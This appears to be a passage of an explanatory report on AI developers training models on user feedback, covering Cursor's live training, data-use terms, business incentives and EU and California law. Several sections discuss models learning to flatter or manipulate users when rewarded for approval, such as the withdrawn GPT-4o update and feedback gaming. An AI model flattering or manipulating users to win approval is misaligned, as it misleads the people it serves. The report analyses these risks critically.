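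In programming, user feedback mostly supplements automatic checks rather than replacing paid raters. Cassano says Cursor doesn't buy practice environments from data suppliers because public code on GitHub provides plenty of material. Users' reactions add information that tests usually lack, such as whether a change was what they wanted.

### Long tasks produce fewer judgements

Programmers increasingly give AI agents work that takes hours. They will return less often and judge a complete result instead of a single edit, which Jackson and colleagues expect to make feedback rarer but clearer. A programmer who used to judge 20 edits a day and now assigns two long tasks a day gives Cursor a tenth as many signals. Programmers may also judge each result less carefully, because a thorough review of a long task can take hours and nobody pays them for it as an AI developer would pay an expert contractor.

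The five-hour cycle is also too short for long tasks. By the time a user judges a six-hour task, Cursor may have replaced the model version that did it. Cassano says the company is now trying to shorten the cycle but will have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer.

A single judgement also gives little information about which of several hundred steps went wrong. Cursor addressed this in Composer 2.5's simulated training by adding feedback at the point of the mistake. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a reminder listing the available tools, then trains the model to give its next words the same probabilities without the reminder as it does with it. This method requires knowing where the mistake was, which a user who rejects a day's work may not know.

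### After the sale to SpaceX

Cursor began training models with SpaceX's AI division in April 2026, and SpaceX completed its purchase of the company on 14 August at an implied value of $60 billion, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026). On 30 November it renamed the product Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

Users' work has remained part of the training data. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, which introduced a joint model in July, says its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers work with AI agents. A model can learn from such records as examples without users' reactions setting the reward. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes model-generated examples and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, and Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* describes a longer run weighted towards problems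 that take many hours. Neither mentions live training, but both mainly describe how the companies built a model before releasing it, so they don't show that Cursor has stopped updating released models on users' reactions.

There is little public evidence that other coding tools do the same. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called Cursor's approach unusual, because most other developers used fixed datasets or paid labellers and released a new model only every few months. They suspect that Copilot's filter learned to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, but a filter only decides whether to show a suggestion and doesn't change the model that writes it. Dzhulgakov encourages companies with popular products to train models on them, but he mainly recommends training in an isolated copy of the product, where a failed attempt doesn't affect a customer.

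## Data terms, laws and business models that affect the use of user signals

Cursor can't learn from programmers who switch on Privacy Mode, and chat model developers face similar limits. Their data terms determine which conversations and votes they may use, and which of those are worth using depends on their business models. The EU's AI Act, California's chatbot law and European privacy law restrict some practices and results, but none of them forbids rewarding a model for its users' approval.

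### What the terms allow

The table compares four developers' terms for consumer accounts. The main sources are Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the answers that xAI (2025) published for users of its chatbot Grok. xAI has since revised its privacy policy, which is now dated 11 October 2026 according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

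| Developer | Ordinary chats | How long it keeps them | Chats the user has rated | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May train on them unless the user turns this off | Five years, or 30 days if the user refuses training | May train on the whole conversation, whatever the setting | Excluded, apart from rated chats |
| OpenAI | May train on them unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | May train on the whole conversation, whatever the setting | Excluded unless they opt in |
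| Google | May train on them while the Keep Activity setting is on | 18 months by default; up to three years if a person reviews them | May use them with the last 24 hours of chats, whatever the setting | Other terms may apply |
| xAI | May train on them unless the user turns this off | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | May train on the feedback, whatever the setting | Excluded |

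At all four companies, users who have opted out of training can still provide training data by voting. Suppose a product handles 100 million consumer exchanges a day, 30 million of them from people who have opted out. If both groups vote on 0.6% of their exchanges, the rate in the logs of Google's coding assistant, the developer can't train on the follow-up messages in those 30 million exchanges but can still use all 600,000 votes.

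Opting out of training may not affect records of behaviour. OpenAI's European privacy policy lists the features people use, the actions they take and the times they visit among the data the company collects, but its training opt-out applies to conversations. A person who has opted out is probably still counted in an A/B test that measures how many users return each day.

Meta's terms are harder to compare because Meta uses the data for more than training its models. It lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data, and since 16 December 2025 it has also used them to personalise content and adverts, a change it announced that October (Meta, 2025). Users in the affected countries can opt out only by not using the AI, according to MacRumors (2025). Meta says it doesn't use sensitive topics such as health and politics to target adverts. Naidu (2025) reports that the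 recorded interactions include feedback given to the AI, so a thumbs-down could change which adverts a person sees without changing the model. Google says it doesn't use Gemini chats to show adverts and will tell users if that changes.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users had explicitly switched this on. In late August 2025 it reversed the default. Anthropic gave existing users until 8 October to choose, after which they couldn't continue using Claude without choosing (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). New users choose when they sign up. Anthropic describes this as giving people the option to contribute. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls it an opt-out, which is more informative because a person who accepts the terms without changing the setting has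 agreed to training.

The change covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions on those accounts. It doesn't cover Claude for Work, the government and education versions, or companies that use the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon and Google.

Anthropic now keeps chats for five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days otherwise. The longer period covers only new chats and old ones that the user resumes. Anthropic won't use deleted conversations in future training, and it doesn't train on "incognito" chats even if the user allows training. In 2024 Anthropic kept submitted feedback for ten years, so the change shortened the period for rated conversations.

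User reactions from five years ago would make a poor reward signal, because they concern a model that nobody uses any more. Old conversations can still supply realistic prompts, and Anthropic also wants them for detecting scams and abuse. The long retention period is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic plans to train on user approval.

When an employee of a business customer clicks a thumbs button, Anthropic can still receive the entire work conversation. It removes user and customer identifiers before using the conversation. The commercial-products version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains how administrators can turn the buttons off.

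### Permission to train is not a reward

If the café owner leaves the training setting on, a developer may use his request only as a prompt or treat his thumbs-up as a reward. The same setting covers both uses, but only training on his approval rewards the model for flattering him.

Of the five companies, only OpenAI has plainly said that it used user votes as a reward, in the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Meta's developers described using such signals mainly to select training examples. xAI now belongs to the same company as Cursor, which has rewarded its coding models for users' reactions, but xAI hasn't said the same about Grok's chat. In its terms, xAI says that chats help it provide "more accurate, relevant, and engaging responses", a goal that such a reward could serve.

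Google says its reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models. Anthropic may train on feedback, but it hasn't said that it uses votes as a reward. An archived Anthropic notice describes human reviewers comparing several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The Claude 4 system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists paid contractors and users who had opted in among its data sources. It doesn't include their shares or explain how Anthropic used each.

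A company's silence about using votes as a reward is weak evidence that it doesn't, since developers disclose little about their training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 revised criteria. The average was just over 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and the companies were especially opaque about training data and how people use their models. xAI scored 14 and got no points for disclosing which usage data it trains on.

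California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, including its sources and owners. Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic and its competitors aren't taking the law seriously. Even a careful list of datasets wouldn't show whether a developer used the users' votes in them as a reward or only to find conversations worth reviewing.

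### Subscriptions, advertising and competition

If a subscription costs $20 a month and 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber pays $200 in total. If 91% renew, the total rises to $222. That 11% increase in revenue gives a developer good reason to look for replies that keep people subscribed.

Whether a developer profits from extra conversation depends on its business model. Suppose each conversation costs the developer five cents in computing. A subscriber who has 100 more of them a month costs an extra $5 and still pays $20. If the same conversations carried adverts worth eight cents each, the developer would gain $3. Subscriptions give the developer a reason to keep a customer, even one who seldom writes, and advertising adds a reason to keep that customer talking. Flattering the café owner may help with both.

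OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, after promising not to optimise for time spent in the product. Anthropic said the same month that it would keep Claude free of adverts, partly because they would give it an incentive to maximise how long people stay and how often they return. Neither promise rules out training on users' votes on responses, and a company that sells subscriptions without adverts still has an incentive to get customers to renew.

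Competition can matter more than either source of income in the short run. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). AP noted that Google had released Gemini 3 the month before. The delay didn't remove the incentive to please users, since an advertising business needs a large audience first.

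### Business customers and reputation

Companies that buy AI for their staff usually insist on keeping their data out of training, and developers agree because they want the business. Developers therefore can't train on the reactions of many professionals at work, such as a lawyer who rejects a model's draft of a contract. They buy the judgement of such professionals from suppliers such as Mercor. Consumer votes are plentiful, but they come disproportionately from people asking about subjects outside their own work, so they are a poor replacement for expert contractors.

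Users can also push back when a company collects too much data. In July 2026 a test found that Grok Build, SpaceX's coding tool, had uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Musk then promised to delete all the user data the company had received that way, which would end any plan to train on it, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Axios adds that Anthropic began keeping data from two of its models for 30 days despite agreements with several business customers to retain nothing. Anthropic said it needed the data for safety work, which suggests that a company can have reasons other than training to risk upsetting its customers.

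Consumers have less bargaining power, but they can refuse. According to Stanford (2025), King and her colleagues studied developers' privacy policies, criticised long retention periods and poor accountability, and advised users to opt out wherever possible. If careful people follow this advice, a growing share of the remaining chats will come from people who don't read the settings.

### What the law forbids

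The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. Under Article 5, nobody may market or use a system that meets three conditions:

- it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- the resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

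A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A developer can break the manipulation ban without intending to distort people's behaviour, because the article covers a system's effects as well as its objective. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines recognise that a system may learn to manipulate because it can game training on human feedback. The threshold of significant harm is high, though. Encouraging a recovering addict to take heroin could well meet it, but praising a café plan probably wouldn't, unless a regulator could show that the praise was manipulative and had led the owner to sign a ruinous lease. Mild flattery of millions of people is even harder to prosecute, because it may not push any one of them into a seriously harmful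 decision. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities doesn't clearly protect someone who is merely lonely or gullible either.

The Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Williams and colleagues could therefore train a manipulative model on simulated users, but a company that updates a released model on its customers' reactions can't rely on that exemption.

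California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. Legislators removed an earlier requirement that operators take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging more use. A second bill, AB 1064, would have barred operators from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably put validating a child's beliefs ahead of the facts or the child's safety. This came much closer than SB 243 to banning the behaviour that training on user approval encourages, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill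 in October 2025.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm and what they do with personal information from conversations. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement, but it doesn't itself forbid anything. The FTC also enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which makes breaking a privacy promise risky. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete both the data it had misused and the face-recognition models built with that data. A chat developer that secretly trained on the conversations of people who had opted out could have to delete the model too.

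The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Companies can ask for consent or argue that they have a "legitimate interest" that people's rights don't override. Google relies on legitimate interest when it uses chats to improve its models. People can object, and information about their health or politics has stronger protection. The same rules apply whether a developer uses a conversation as a prompt or the vote attached to it as a reward. A developer that already complies for training in general may still need to explain a new use of the data.

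Regulators' attitudes affect what companies attempt. According to PPC Land, a German court allowed Meta to train on Europeans' data in 2025 despite a challenge from the privacy group noyb. Open Terms Archive's *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* reports that Meta still left the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of its plan to personalise adverts with AI conversations.

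### Whose judgement should count

Users are arguably better judges than contractors because they know what they wanted and live with the answers. The 40 contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, and OpenAI's researchers wrote their instructions. Users had no say in choosing the raters or writing the instructions. Paid raters also don't always apply a disinterested standard, since Meta told its annotators to choose the more engaging reply.

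Overruling users can also be condescending. Many of the people who protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o were adults who liked its warmth and knew it was a program. A company needs a reason beyond its own taste to override their preference.

However, training on votes lets each user influence other people's conversations. The café owner is entitled to ask for encouragement, and a model can give it without any change to its training. But if his thumbs-up becomes a reward, it also affects how the model answers the next person with a business plan, who may want to hear about problems with the rent.

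Votes don't represent users equally either. If 900 people each send five messages a week, 100 people each send 200, and everyone votes at the same rate per message, the 100 heavy users cast 82% of the votes. The heaviest users also fared worst in OpenAI's research, so they may need protection more than extra influence.

A user's approval also carries less authority when the model helped produce it, especially if the model shaped the standard the user judges the model by. Similarly, courts can set aside a will if a beneficiary used undue influence on the person who signed it, even though the signature is genuine.

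Users can influence a model without scoring its replies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the principles that won support. People voting on general rules aren't rating the model's replies, so it can't get a higher score by flattering them. But they may endorse a principle they would dislike in practice, so developers would still need to check it against users' reactions to real answers.
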